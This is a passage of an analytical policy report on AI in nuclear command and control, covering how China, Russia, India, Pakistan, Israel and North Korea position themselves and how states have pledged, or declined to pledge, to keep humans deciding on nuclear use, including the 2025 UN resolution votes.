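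In this account, the danger comes at least as much from conventional surveillance and drones as from AI inside nuclear command. An American promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons would not reduce the danger from surveillance and drones, because American officers could use them to find and threaten Chinese missiles even with people making every decision.

Later writers have developed both sides. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and reduce the chance of misjudgment. Yuan cites an article by Zhang from the same year for the opposite danger, that AI could leave less time for decisions and produce wrong assessments from poor or biased data. The two arguments are compatible because the effect depends on how well the system works and how much leaders trust it. Zhang's arguments also show that Chinese experts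 do not divide neatly into optimists and pessimists.

Lu Chuanying, a cyberspace governance specialist, wrote in 2025 that leaders might doubt an opaque AI system's conclusions in an emergency, just when they needed them. Opacity also makes a crisis harder to manage because, as Yuan explains, neither adversary can easily predict how the other's AI will reach a decision.

Chinese researchers have recently paid close attention to the combination of AI with American long-range weapons and missile defence. Yuan describes a fear that American surveillance will find China's land- and sea-based launchers, precise conventional or nuclear strikes will destroy most of them, and better missile defences will stop the rest. Tianjiao Jiang believes the government shares some of these concerns. Jiang's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* describes growing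 worry in Beijing about "cross-domain entanglement", in which new technologies connect kinds of warfare that used to be separate.

The experts disagree on a remedy. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* ("International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence"), compare proposals to borrow from past arms control, to ban lethal autonomous weapons completely, and to regulate how the technology develops. They conclude that none is likely to prevail soon.

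### Is the 2025 wording a retreat?

The white paper, which came out a year after the statement with Biden, uses the phrase "relevant weapons systems". This looks to Saalman like a return to broader wording, and she takes it as one sign that China's position is "subject to ambiguity and change".

China's white paper of November 2025 seems to have returned to the country's usual language, with the nuclear sentence of 2024 as the exception. The foreign ministry had already used the general phrase in April, and the phrase goes back to 2021, which makes a deliberate withdrawal in November less likely. The section of the white paper that contains the phrase covers military AI as a whole, so general wording was to be expected there. The information office also added the word "all", which made the English version slightly broader than April's.

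The white paper's nuclear section is harder to explain in this way because it is specific. It lists China's past nuclear commitments, including a 1998 declaration with the United States that neither would target its nuclear weapons at the other, and the 2022 P5 statement that a nuclear war must never be fought. It even mentions that China gave notice of a missile test in September 2024. Yet it leaves out the statement with Biden, made two months after that test. Hostility towards Washington does not fully explain the omission, since the 1998 declaration was also made with an American president.

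The white paper does not make clear why the office left out the 2024 statement. The office may have considered it AI policy, and the paper's AI section lists only China's own proposals and its work at the UN. Or the office may not have wanted to make one sentence from a summit a permanent part of Chinese nuclear doctrine.

The difference in wording would matter if only the general phrase remained, because China could then keep every missile under human control and still let software shape the decision to fire. The 2024 sentence addresses that decision directly. The term "weapon system", at least in the ordinary sense, covers missiles but not a program that alerts leaders to an attack.

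China did not withdraw the 2024 statement or claim an exception to it in 2025, so "retreat" is too strong a word. The white paper's description of strict obedience to the Central Military Commission is also consistent with human control of a launch. But the white paper was an obvious place for the information office to repeat the promise as China's own policy, and the office left it out. China's explicit promise still rests on a joint statement with another government, unlike the Pentagon's 2022 promise.

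## Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea: little or nothing on nuclear use

China has promised, jointly with the United States, that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But in October 2025, Su and colleagues found no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. They did not include Pakistan in that group.

In 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues) had already found that every nuclear-armed state had made AI a priority, but that official sources contained little about its place in their nuclear forces.

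### Russia's national strategy

Russia's national AI strategy is attached to the decree *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation*, which President Vladimir Putin signed on 10 October 2019. The strategy runs to 2030 and covers research, software, data, hardware, training and regulation. It lists only civil uses, such as predicting equipment failures, planning supplies, diagnosing illness and adapting lessons to pupils. It does not mention the armed forces, though national security is one of its general goals, along with the well-being of the population and a competitive economy.

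One passage could apply to nuclear command, although the drafters were probably thinking of civilian offices. It calls for rules that would let information systems make some decisions for public authorities, except in functions "aimed at ensuring the safety of the public and the nation". That exception would cover nuclear command on any ordinary reading. But it only limits a plan to loosen regulation and does not forbid the defence ministry from automating anything.

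The strategy also rules out using AI to intentionally harm people or companies. Taken literally, this would ban every AI weapon, so it was almost certainly not meant for the armed forces.

The strategy acknowledges that neural networks are "extremely difficult to interpret", so users may doubt the results and reject them. It treats this doubt as an obstacle to adoption. In a missile-warning centre, doubt could be an advantage, as it was in 1983 when Petrov distrusted his computer.

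Putin revised the strategy on 15 February 2024 with about 40 pages of amendments, according to the state news agency TASS. DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024) lists new definitions, including "large generative models" and "strong artificial intelligence". Another addition attributes new challenges partly to "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries", meaning sanctions.

In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI. *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (Business Magazine, 2026) quotes its remit as the economy, the social sphere and public administration. But on 10 April he told a government meeting that Russia needed its own language models to "guarantee security and defense capabilities" (TASS, *Russia needs to develop its own LLMs to guarantee its progress*). Putin therefore links AI to defence more openly in speeches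 than in the decrees that set up his civil AI policy.

### Russian military planning and the UN papers

The defence ministry has planned its use of AI separately. Chatham House's *Military applications of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes a network of research organisations that the ministry had built over several years. Sergey Shoigu, then defence minister, wanted AI in the "weapons that determine the future appearance of the Armed Forces", a phrase that could cover nuclear missiles as well as drones. In 2021 the government made AI a priority of its next long-term armament programme.

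By August 2022 the ministry had a department for AI. Its head, Vasily Yelistratov, said it was using experience from the war in Ukraine to make weapons "more efficient and smarter", according to TASS's *Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems* (2022). That year the ministry also adopted a "concept" for developing and using weapons with AI, the nearest Russian equivalent of the British and American defence AI strategies. Russian diplomats gave the concept's title, but not its contents, in a 2025 submission to the UN.

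That submission and a longer working paper of June 2026 are the fullest recent statements of Russia's position on military AI, and neither mentions nuclear weapons.

In 2025 the Russian Federation called human control "an important constraint" but insisted that each state choose its own form of control, which need not be direct. It listed methods such as making a system more reliable, restricting its targets, limiting where and how long it operates, testing it in realistic conditions, and training its operators. On this view, a government could claim to have kept human control through engineering and training, even if nobody approved the system's individual actions.

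The submission also requires a way to change what a weapon is doing or switch it off, but this can be done by "a human operator or the upper-level control system". If that system were software, the requirement could be met without a human intervening. The phrase may refer to a headquarters staffed by officers, since military "control systems" normally include people, but the submission does not specify this.

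Their advice on reducing risk bears more directly on nuclear command. They recommend giving priority to AI that gathers and processes information for military decisions, presumably because a person still decides whether to use force. This is sensible enough for conventional weapons, but in a nuclear crisis a mistaken warning might be as dangerous as a faulty weapon, because leaders would have only minutes to discover the mistake.

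The Russian Federation (2026) largely kept to this position in June. It said the main advantage of AI is speed, including in decision-making, and called talks on restrictions "premature" until states agree on basic terms. It also wanted states to share information about military AI only voluntarily, and pointed out that international law does not oblige them to publish their legal reviews of new weapons.

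In one paper, Russian diplomats object to the Western idea of "responsible" military AI because nobody has agreed who would judge a state's conduct, or by what criteria. They suspect that the leading countries would write rules that restrict "undesirable" competitors but not themselves. The complaint about vagueness is fair, but Russia's own position is no more exact. In the same paper, the diplomats reject "reliability" as a subjective term that has no place in the talks, then list greater reliability first among their methods of human control.

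Russia's clearest rule on who decides to use nuclear weapons is in its nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised in November 2024. The doctrine reserves that decision to the president. One of the conditions for use is "reliable" information about a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that are crossing into Russia. The doctrine does not specify whether people must judge that the information is reliable or software may do so. Like Britain's promise of political control, it covers the final decision much more fully than the warning that leads to it.

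### What Russian specialists write

Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, compared the five NPT nuclear-weapon states for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. She looked for sources on five uses of AI: early warning, surveillance, decision support, targeting and secure communications. She could cite official US documents on all five uses, but only experts for Russia, which she judged less transparent than China. Her search was not exhaustive, so she may have missed some official Russian statements.

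The experts she cites expect AI to detect threats quickly and predict the damage from an attack. They say AI already helps to guard fixed and mobile sites and patrol routes, and they see a use for it in planning retaliation. They also describe a possible "semi-automatic" transmission of launch orders, which would speed up an order that had presumably come from a person.

Russian specialists disagree about how widely to use AI. Some want it throughout the command structure, not just in isolated tasks. Others think it is most useful for narrow tasks such as processing radar signals, where they expect a malfunction to do comparatively little harm. A few worry that even limited uses could make a crisis less stable. Saltini found general agreement that people should keep the central role in decisions on nuclear use.

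She also links Russian interest in AI to the survival of the command system. Russian doctrine treats an attack on nuclear command as a possible reason to use nuclear weapons, and after such an attack the General Staff would have to communicate with forces across a very large country. A Russian planner might therefore value AI more for maintaining communications than for choosing targets.

The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a review of the Russian literature, found two groups of authors who seldom overlap. Military authors write about technical problems in military journals, while scholars of international relations write about stability and arms control. One military example in the review is a model for diagnosing faults in the equipment of the Strategic Missile Forces, which concerns maintenance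 rather than launch decisions.

Some Russian specialists also worry that AI-enabled drones could attack nuclear forces or their command posts. Ukraine's strikes on Russian radars and bombers have since made this less hypothetical. The review suggests that states discuss which nuclear systems should be off limits to cyberattack. Moscow and Washington once made a similar agreement not to interfere with each other's means of monitoring arms treaties. The review also recommends a shared glossary, because even Russian specialists lack common terms for AI.

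### Perimeter: what is documented and what is reported

Many people outside Russia suspect that it automated nuclear retaliation decades ago. They are thinking of Perimeter, the Soviet system of command rockets.

The rockets are well documented. A command rocket carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcasts launch orders as it flies over the missile fields. Soviet engineers began flight tests in 1979. In November 1984 a command rocket sent an order to a ballistic missile at another test site, and the missile took off. Perimeter went on duty in 1985. In December 2011 General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, confirmed to a Russian newspaper that it was still on combat duty.

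It is less certain how the order would reach the command rocket. The best-known account comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired officer who had worked on the system. He said the leadership would first have to activate Perimeter during a crisis. Sensors would then have to register nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and contact with the leadership would have to fail. If all three conditions held, authority to launch the command rockets would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.

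In Yarynich's account, machines check whether an attack has happened, but junior officers still send the order, acting on a decision political leaders made in advance. Britain's sealed letters to submarine commanders work on a similar principle. Soviet officials considered a fully automatic mode, the "Dead Hand" of popular accounts, but did not adopt it.

Nobody outside the Russian system can say with confidence what software Perimeter uses today. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 2018 that it had been improved, which might mean new radios, new sensors or new computers. There is no public evidence that it uses machine learning.

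The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, which is odd for a deterrent, since an enemy has to know about a system to be deterred by it. Yarynich thought its main value was to calm Soviet leaders, who would be under less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning if they knew that someone would retaliate even after their deaths. Russian politicians have since invoked the system publicly. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, reminded Donald Trump of the "Dead Hand", as Perimeter is also known, during a quarrel on social media.

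### India

India's national AI strategy, with the slogan "AI for All" in its title, came out in June 2018. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, chose health, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport as its five areas, and did not include defence.

By then the defence ministry had set up its own AI task force. Saalman records that an official release of May 2018 listed nuclear warfare alongside aviation, naval, land, cyber and biological warfare. The release gave no details, so "nuclear" could have meant protecting troops from radiation or planning a nuclear strike.

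In July 2022, the ministry's Department of Defence Production published a report on AI in defence. Saalman found that even the word "nuclear" was gone, although the report covered robots, autonomous weapons, command systems, cybersecurity, logistics and manufacturing. The omission may reflect the department's role rather than a decision to hide something, since it handles arms production, not nuclear command.

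Indian officials mostly write about military AI as a way to guard borders and to counter terrorism, smuggling and illegal immigration. Saalman points out that these subjects are also relevant to nuclear weapons, because India's main border disputes are with China and Pakistan, which both have them.

India has been more open about who would order a nuclear strike. In a 2003 press release, the government said that only the Political Council of its Nuclear Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, can authorise nuclear use. An Executive Council under the national security adviser "provides inputs for decision making" and carries out the orders. The government also promised not to use nuclear weapons first, though it kept the option of responding with nuclear weapons to a major biological or chemical attack.

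Nothing in this arrangement would allow a machine to authorise a launch. The Executive Council could use AI to prepare its "inputs", but the 2003 release has no rule about this, since it was written long before modern machine learning.

In May 2025 India submitted a paper to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which deal with conventional arms. India called "human judgement and oversight" essential and defined full autonomy as having a human out of the loop in the "cumulative execution" of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. The word "cumulative" makes the definition much narrower, because a weapon would seem to fall outside it if a person took part in any one step. India also wanted to exempt uncrewed vehicles, and weapons already in use with a human in or on the loop.

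Saalman reports a "concerted refusal" by Indian envoys to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together. She bases this on interviews with officials in 2018, which are a weak guide to what they would say now. She also notes that coverage of an international AI partnership that India helped to lead once mentioned the lessons of nuclear disarmament, and that these references have been disappearing from the internet. This may just be the result of poor archiving.

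Retired officers have said more. Prakash Menon, a retired lieutenant general, argued in 2023 that India should declare that it will not use AI to launch nuclear weapons autonomously. Others have called for human oversight, transparency and confidence-building measures between rivals. Menon's pledge would require India to give up very little, since it only restates for machines what the 2003 release already implies. For the same reason, it would not settle what information software may provide to the Executive Council.

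### Pakistan

Pakistan's cabinet approved a national AI policy in July 2025. The ministry for information technology wrote the policy, which sets a target of training a million people by 2030. Its six pillars include innovation funding, public awareness, secure AI, infrastructure and international partnerships, and none of them is about defence.

Pakistan has addressed military AI at the UN. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Defence Minister Khawaja Asif warned that AI could lower the threshold for using force and leave less time for diplomacy. He also accused India of using autonomous munitions and fast dual-capable cruise missiles against Pakistan in that year's fighting, and called it the first such attack by one nuclear-armed state on another. His statement was partly an attack on India, but the danger he described is real, because a country that detects an incoming dual-capable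 missile cannot tell from radar whether the warhead is nuclear or conventional.

Pakistan also seems to have accepted human control over nuclear use. In June 2025, SIPRI counted "just over half" of the nine nuclear-armed states as having explicitly promised it, which means five. Four are the United States, Britain, France and China. The fifth is presumably Pakistan, because Su and colleagues listed the other four states as lacking a clear position.

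In 2012 Pakistan's military announced that it had monitored a missile test through a "fully automated" Strategic Command and Control Support System. The announcement described a digital network that shows leaders a continuous picture of the nuclear forces. "Automated" does not appear to mean that the system could order a launch.

Pakistan is weaker than India, which could make AI attractive to its nuclear planners. Boulanin and colleagues argue that a weaker state that improves its nuclear forces with AI may restore some balance, while a dominant state that does so may undermine its opponent's deterrent. Both could happen in South Asia, since AI could help Pakistan protect its mobile missiles and help India find them.

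### Israel and North Korea

Israel has civil AI programmes, and in December 2023 it published a policy on AI regulation and ethics. Its army has acknowledged using AI to help find targets for air strikes. But the government neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Its standard statement is that Israel will not be the first to "introduce" them to the Middle East.

Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it cannot make a public commitment about AI in its nuclear command without acknowledging an arsenal. This policy also limits what outsiders can find out. Boulanin and colleagues individually examined the AI and military modernisation plans of the eight other nuclear-armed states, but not Israel's.

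Boulanin and colleagues found little official AI policy for North Korea. They drew timelines of recent AI policy for the other seven states, but for North Korea they listed universities that study AI. More has come out since then, mostly through state media. In 2025, state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of AI-equipped attack drones, which are conventional weapons, and had ordered faster development of the technology.

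North Korea's most relevant text is its September 2022 law on nuclear forces, which is not about AI. It gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear weapons. The law also requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command system.

"Automatically" could mean that a machine launches missiles when it loses contact with Kim. It could equally mean that officers have standing orders to fire, which would need no advanced technology and is easier to imagine in a country with few early-warning sensors. The legislators did not explain which they meant, and they may have wanted foreign governments to worry about both.

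### The case for saying little, and the objection

Secrecy about command arrangements has a military purpose, because published details could help an enemy deceive a warning system or learn how orders travel and so how to block them. Saltini expects governments and others to make dedicated efforts to compromise their adversaries' AI.

Ambiguity can also deter an attack on the leadership. If Kim promised that no nuclear weapon would be fired without his personal order, his enemies might conclude that they could prevent retaliation by killing him first. The 2022 law seems designed to remove that temptation. Perimeter has a similar effect now that people know it exists, perhaps more so because they do not know exactly how it works.

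This is a good argument against promising that one particular leader will authorise every launch, but a poor one against promising that some person will. A state can rule out a launch by software alone and still delegate authority to officers in a bunker without telling anyone who or where they are.

Sceptics of pledges can also argue that nobody can verify them. A pledge of human control will do little to reassure a rival that already distrusts Moscow or Pyongyang, and the state that makes it may regret the restriction if the technology improves.

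The objection to silence is that rivals will assume the worst. Chen and Zhu worry that fear of a rival's AI could push a state into dangerous steps. Boulanin and colleagues agree, and add that this could happen before the technology is fully developed. *Waltzing into uncertainty*, a recent article on deterrence theory, adds that states have different ideas of how deterrence works, so one government may misjudge what another intends to do with AI. The article recommends more transparency and confidence-building measures.

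Saltini wants the P5 to use their reports to NPT meetings to explain how they manage the risks of AI. This would cover only Russia among the five states in this section. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The danger of hidden AI can be overstated. Boulanin and colleagues find it hard to imagine AI alone causing nuclear use, and they consider political tension and poor communication at least as important. But unexplained silence is a form of poor communication, and it is most harmful between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, who would have very little time to ask each other questions in a crisis.

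On balance, secrecy is justified for sensors, software and lines of communication, but not for a basic rule about who decides on nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France have stated such a rule without publishing the design of their command systems. Russia and India would give up little by doing the same, since both already reserve the decision for political leaders. Israel could not state such a rule for its own weapons without admitting that it has them, but it could support a rule for all nuclear-armed states without saying whether it is one.

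## What nuclear-armed states have agreed together

No text commits all nine nuclear-armed states, or even all of the P5, to leave nuclear decisions to people. Since 2022 some of them have made political statements on the subject, either with allies or with a rival. In 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to turn those statements into a demand on all states. None of the nine voted for the resolution, although the Assembly had approvingly quoted promises made by four of them.

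### Three allies and an American declaration

In August 2022 Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint working paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In it they promised "human control and involvement" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. China and Russia did not join the promise. Russia blocked the conference's final document that month, but the three allies did not need other states' consent because a working paper gives only the views of the states that submit it.

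The United States then tried to make the promise a general standard. In February 2023 the State Department published a draft *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a list of good practices with no legal force. Under one clause, worded almost identically to the 2022 paper, all states should keep human control over nuclear decisions.

The final version, which the United States presented with its first endorsers in November 2023, left out the February clause asking for people to take part in each critical step. The closest remaining provision was a general request that senior officials oversee military AI in "high-consequence applications", which would surely include nuclear command. But an official can oversee a programme without taking part in each critical step.

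More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, though not China or Russia. The State Department deleted the only clause that applied specifically to nuclear weapons, and did not explain why in the text. The deletion probably made endorsement easier, because most of the endorsing states have no nuclear weapons and some want to abolish them, so they had little reason to endorse rules for using them.

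### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands held the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023, the same week that the American draft appeared. Some 60 governments endorsed the summit's Call to Action, a short appeal for the responsible military use of AI. They included China, which does not usually endorse REAIM texts. The Call to Action did not mention nuclear weapons, so it contained no nuclear commitments for China or the United States.

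At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, governments restored the nuclear clause. Their Blueprint for Action used the 2022 formula, including the words "informing and executing", and added that this was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". The addition let countries that oppose nuclear weapons support the clause without seeming to accept them. The Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025) counts 60 signatories and lists the United States, Britain and France as the only permanent members of the Security Council among them. China did not endorse the Blueprint, though it had endorsed the earlier text, which had no nuclear clause.

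Support shrank at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing document. Britain and France endorsed it, but China declined, as did the United States, which had been writing such documents itself three years earlier.

### Biden and Xi in November 2024

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said that the United States, France and Britain had promised that only people would decide on nuclear use. "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation," he told journalists, according to The News' *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. He called the promise "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour" and wanted the P5 to take it up together.

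The P5 governments have sponsored a dialogue on nuclear risk between experts and young scholars since 2009, but as of February 2025 it did not cover AI, according to the Future of Life Institute.

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not sign a joint document, but each government included the statement in its own account of the meeting.

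Xi accepted less than the three allies had promised in 2022, because the sentence covers the decision but not the actions that inform it or carry it out. His agreement was still a considerable step, as it came only six months after Dean's request and China had refused to sign the Seoul text in the meantime. Russia has made no similar statement.

### The General Assembly's demand

Mexico, which has no nuclear weapons, made the first attempt to cover all nine nuclear-armed states. In October 2025 it introduced a resolution on AI in nuclear command in the First Committee, where UN members debate disarmament. The full General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23. Such resolutions are recommendations, regardless of their wording.

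The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated the weapons. It also urges "nuclear-weapon States" to publish policies that affirm that AI in these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and that put this rule into practice. Governments are to report voluntarily on their measures, as far as national security allows. The resolution also puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year.

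The preamble's reasons are that AI could leave less time to respond, distort the information on which people act, and produce "hallucinations", which are confident but false outputs. Members took note of the sentence agreed by Biden and Xi and urged "other similar explicit declarations". They also quoted the longer formula about "informing and executing" but credited it only to France and Britain, although the United States had helped write it.

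The committee had approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a disarmament campaigners' newsletter. The final vote was 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were six nuclear-armed states, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that all nine nuclear-armed states either opposed the text or abstained, so the other three abstained.

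| State | Vote on resolution 80/23 | Public promise that people will decide on nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Yes, with Britain and France in 2022 and with China in 2024 |
| Britain | Against | Yes, 2022 |
| France | Against | Yes, 2022 |
| Russia | Against | None about AI; its doctrine reserves the decision to the president |
| Israel | Against | None |
| North Korea | Against | None |
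| China | Abstained | Yes, with the United States in 2024 |
| India | Abstained | Yes, in explaining this vote in 2025 |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Apparently, judging by SIPRI's count |

The votes do not follow the promises. The three states with the most detailed pledge voted with three that have made none.

### Why states voted against their own promise

France delivered its *Explanation of vote* (2025) on 31 October on behalf of itself, Britain and the United States. The three governments objected that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, then repeated their "long-standing commitment" to human control, using the full wording of 2022.

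On its own, this complaint is a weak reason to vote no. Australia made the same complaint but voted in favour because it thought the text sent "an important demand signal" about human control, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Japan, which also wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, abstained.

The complaint makes more sense given what the resolution counts as a benefit. Its one paragraph on opportunities is about disarmament, for example using AI to verify that a state has dismantled its warheads. It does not acknowledge that AI might make nuclear command safer or more reliable, which is the benefit that interests the armed forces. When India explained its abstention, its delegate argued that AI could have "positive effects in enhancing NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) and that nobody should stigmatise a whole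 technology, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

The resolution also goes further than any of the pledges. The three allies promised human control of "critical" actions, and they decide which actions are critical. The Assembly demanded control and oversight of the systems themselves, which, read literally, include the software that routes messages between headquarters. It also asked for published policies, reports and another debate a year later. A government could intend to keep people in charge and still not want 118 others to review how it does so. The three allies did not give this reason, but in the same speech they rejected several other resolutions over language they considered incompatible with their security.

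Russia spoke more openly about who should take part. Its delegate wanted such talks to take place "primarily among states possessing nuclear weapons potential" and as part of wider discussions of strategic stability. He called the initiative premature because states have no shared definition of artificial intelligence or human control, which would make any commitment "speculative in nature". This matches Russia's position on conventional weapons. The objection is partly right, since Switzerland, which voted in favour, complained that the text does not address what is particular about human control of nuclear weapons. But the resolution Russia voted against asked states to develop "common understandings" on this subject.

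China's abstention at first seems odder, because the Assembly had cited China's statement with Biden as a model. A likely reason is the resolution's request to publish policies. In the same round of votes, China objected to another resolution that it thought would turn nuclear transparency into a uniform standard, saying such measures should be voluntary and fit national conditions. North Korea, also commenting on other resolutions, told the committee that no resolution should put its nuclear status up for discussion. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists no explanation of vote on AI from North Korea or Israel.

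Delegations can ask for a separate vote on any paragraph, and governments often do so to support one part of a text they otherwise reject. The same list shows that the United States, Britain, France and Russia all requested such votes on this resolution. The Assembly voted separately on only two paragraphs. The one on AI's technical flaws passed by 104 to 7 with 47 abstentions, and the one that put the subject on the next agenda passed by 104 to 8 with 44 abstentions. Nobody asked for a separate vote on the demand for human control, which helps to explain the result. The opponents never had to vote against that demand by itself, and the three allies gave up an easy way to support it.

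Not all of the opponents objected to discussing military AI at the UN. On the same day, the Assembly approved a more general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it too, but Britain and France did not, so their objection seems to have been to the nuclear part. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* attributes both American votes to the Trump administration's general outlook on advanced AI.

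Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition in the search for agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back".

One of the two useful statements from the debate came on 3 November, when India's delegate said that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". The statement was official and public, though it was only a sentence in an explanation of vote and not the formal declaration that Prakash Menon had wanted.

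In the other statement, the Trump administration joined the French speech and so restated the whole 2022 promise, including the word "informing", which covers the work that precedes a president's decision. Both the Biden and Trump administrations have therefore supported that part of the promise, Biden's in its posture review and Trump's through its diplomats. However, Trump's diplomats did so seven months before he cancelled Biden's AI guidance in June 2026, so their support is weaker evidence of American policy now.

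### Two treaty conferences in 2026

NPT members held their next review conference from 27 April to 22 May 2026. This was the natural occasion for the P5 to make the promise together, as Dean had wanted. The three allies had said in their explanation of vote that they wanted the conference to succeed.

But the mood at the conference was poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired a few months before. WILPF's *NPT News in Review* (2026), a campaigners' bulletin from the conference, headed its opening editorial with an image of gas lights and a lit match.

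The P5 made no joint promise on AI at the conference. In September, Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, was still calling for the major nuclear-armed states to commit formally. He wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026) that they had "failed to engage in sustained discussions" on how to put the principle into practice.

The most recent appeal came from the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021 and bans the weapons for its members. At the end of the treaty's first review conference, on 4 December 2026, they called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control and warned against bringing AI into nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the meeting, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control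 of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report.

The call does not bind any of the states it addresses. Britain, France and the United States deny that the treaty creates any obligation for them or contributes to customary law. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, nevertheless argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers. She pointed out that Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests a week before, and that France had just expanded its compensation law for test victims. If she is right, outside pressure can affect how governments treat people harmed by their tests, but that is far from influencing how they design command systems.

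### Trump and Xi in 2026

The U.S. and Chinese presidents discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026, and their governments described the results differently. After the September summit, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help in a crisis, but neither measure is a promise about who makes a decision.

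Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he did not describe any. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That phrase resembles the general wording China has used since 2021.

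The most specific claim came from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

If Bessent's account is accurate, the two leaders went beyond the 2024 sentence by covering all "military decisions", which include conventional strikes as well as nuclear ones. But they promised less human control, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. There is no agreed text, only Bessent's spoken description and a published Chinese account that is too general to confirm or contradict it. The 2024 sentence, which both governments published, is still much better evidence of what they have agreed about nuclear weapons.

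### A norm, or a way to avoid something harder?

Supporters of short political statements think these statements build a norm, a standard that governments come to expect of each other even though no court can enforce it. Two presidents can agree on a sentence in an afternoon, whereas a treaty would need definitions and inspections that might take years to negotiate. Other governments can then cite the sentence. The record since 2022 fits this account fairly well. Three allies made the promise, China accepted part of it, the General Assembly presented both versions as examples, and India stated its own. Kimball, who is critical of the nuclear powers, writes of a "growing international consensus" that machines must never replace human judgment in a launch.

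Kimball criticises the nuclear powers for not going beyond this principle. He calls it "necessary" but "insufficient", because it has no agreed definitions and nobody is held accountable for following it. Armed forces are already using AI. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, where they help analyse and interpret large streams of data. Kimball quoted the remark in a July speech, the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), and warned that speed could weaken human oversight of nuclear plans as well as of the final decision.

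The pledge is unlikely to have caused the three allies to reject the text that asked them to publish how they keep it. Russia, Israel and North Korea had no such pledge and voted the same way, and the nuclear-armed states would probably have resisted outside scrutiny of their command systems anyway. Some critics would say that the pledge helps governments refuse anything stricter, and the joint explanation of vote looks like an example, because the allies offered the pledge itself as reassurance. There has been no draft treaty for the nuclear-armed states to reject, so it is impossible to say whether the pledges have displaced one.

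Another weakness of the norm is that it has narrowed as it spread. The 2022 promise covered the work that informs a decision, the decision itself and its execution. Xi and India accepted only the part about the decision, which is the easiest to accept because leaders want to keep that power anyway. The promise would restrain a government only if it stopped the armed forces from adopting something they wanted, such as a faster warning system that nobody had time to check. There is no publicly known case of this happening.

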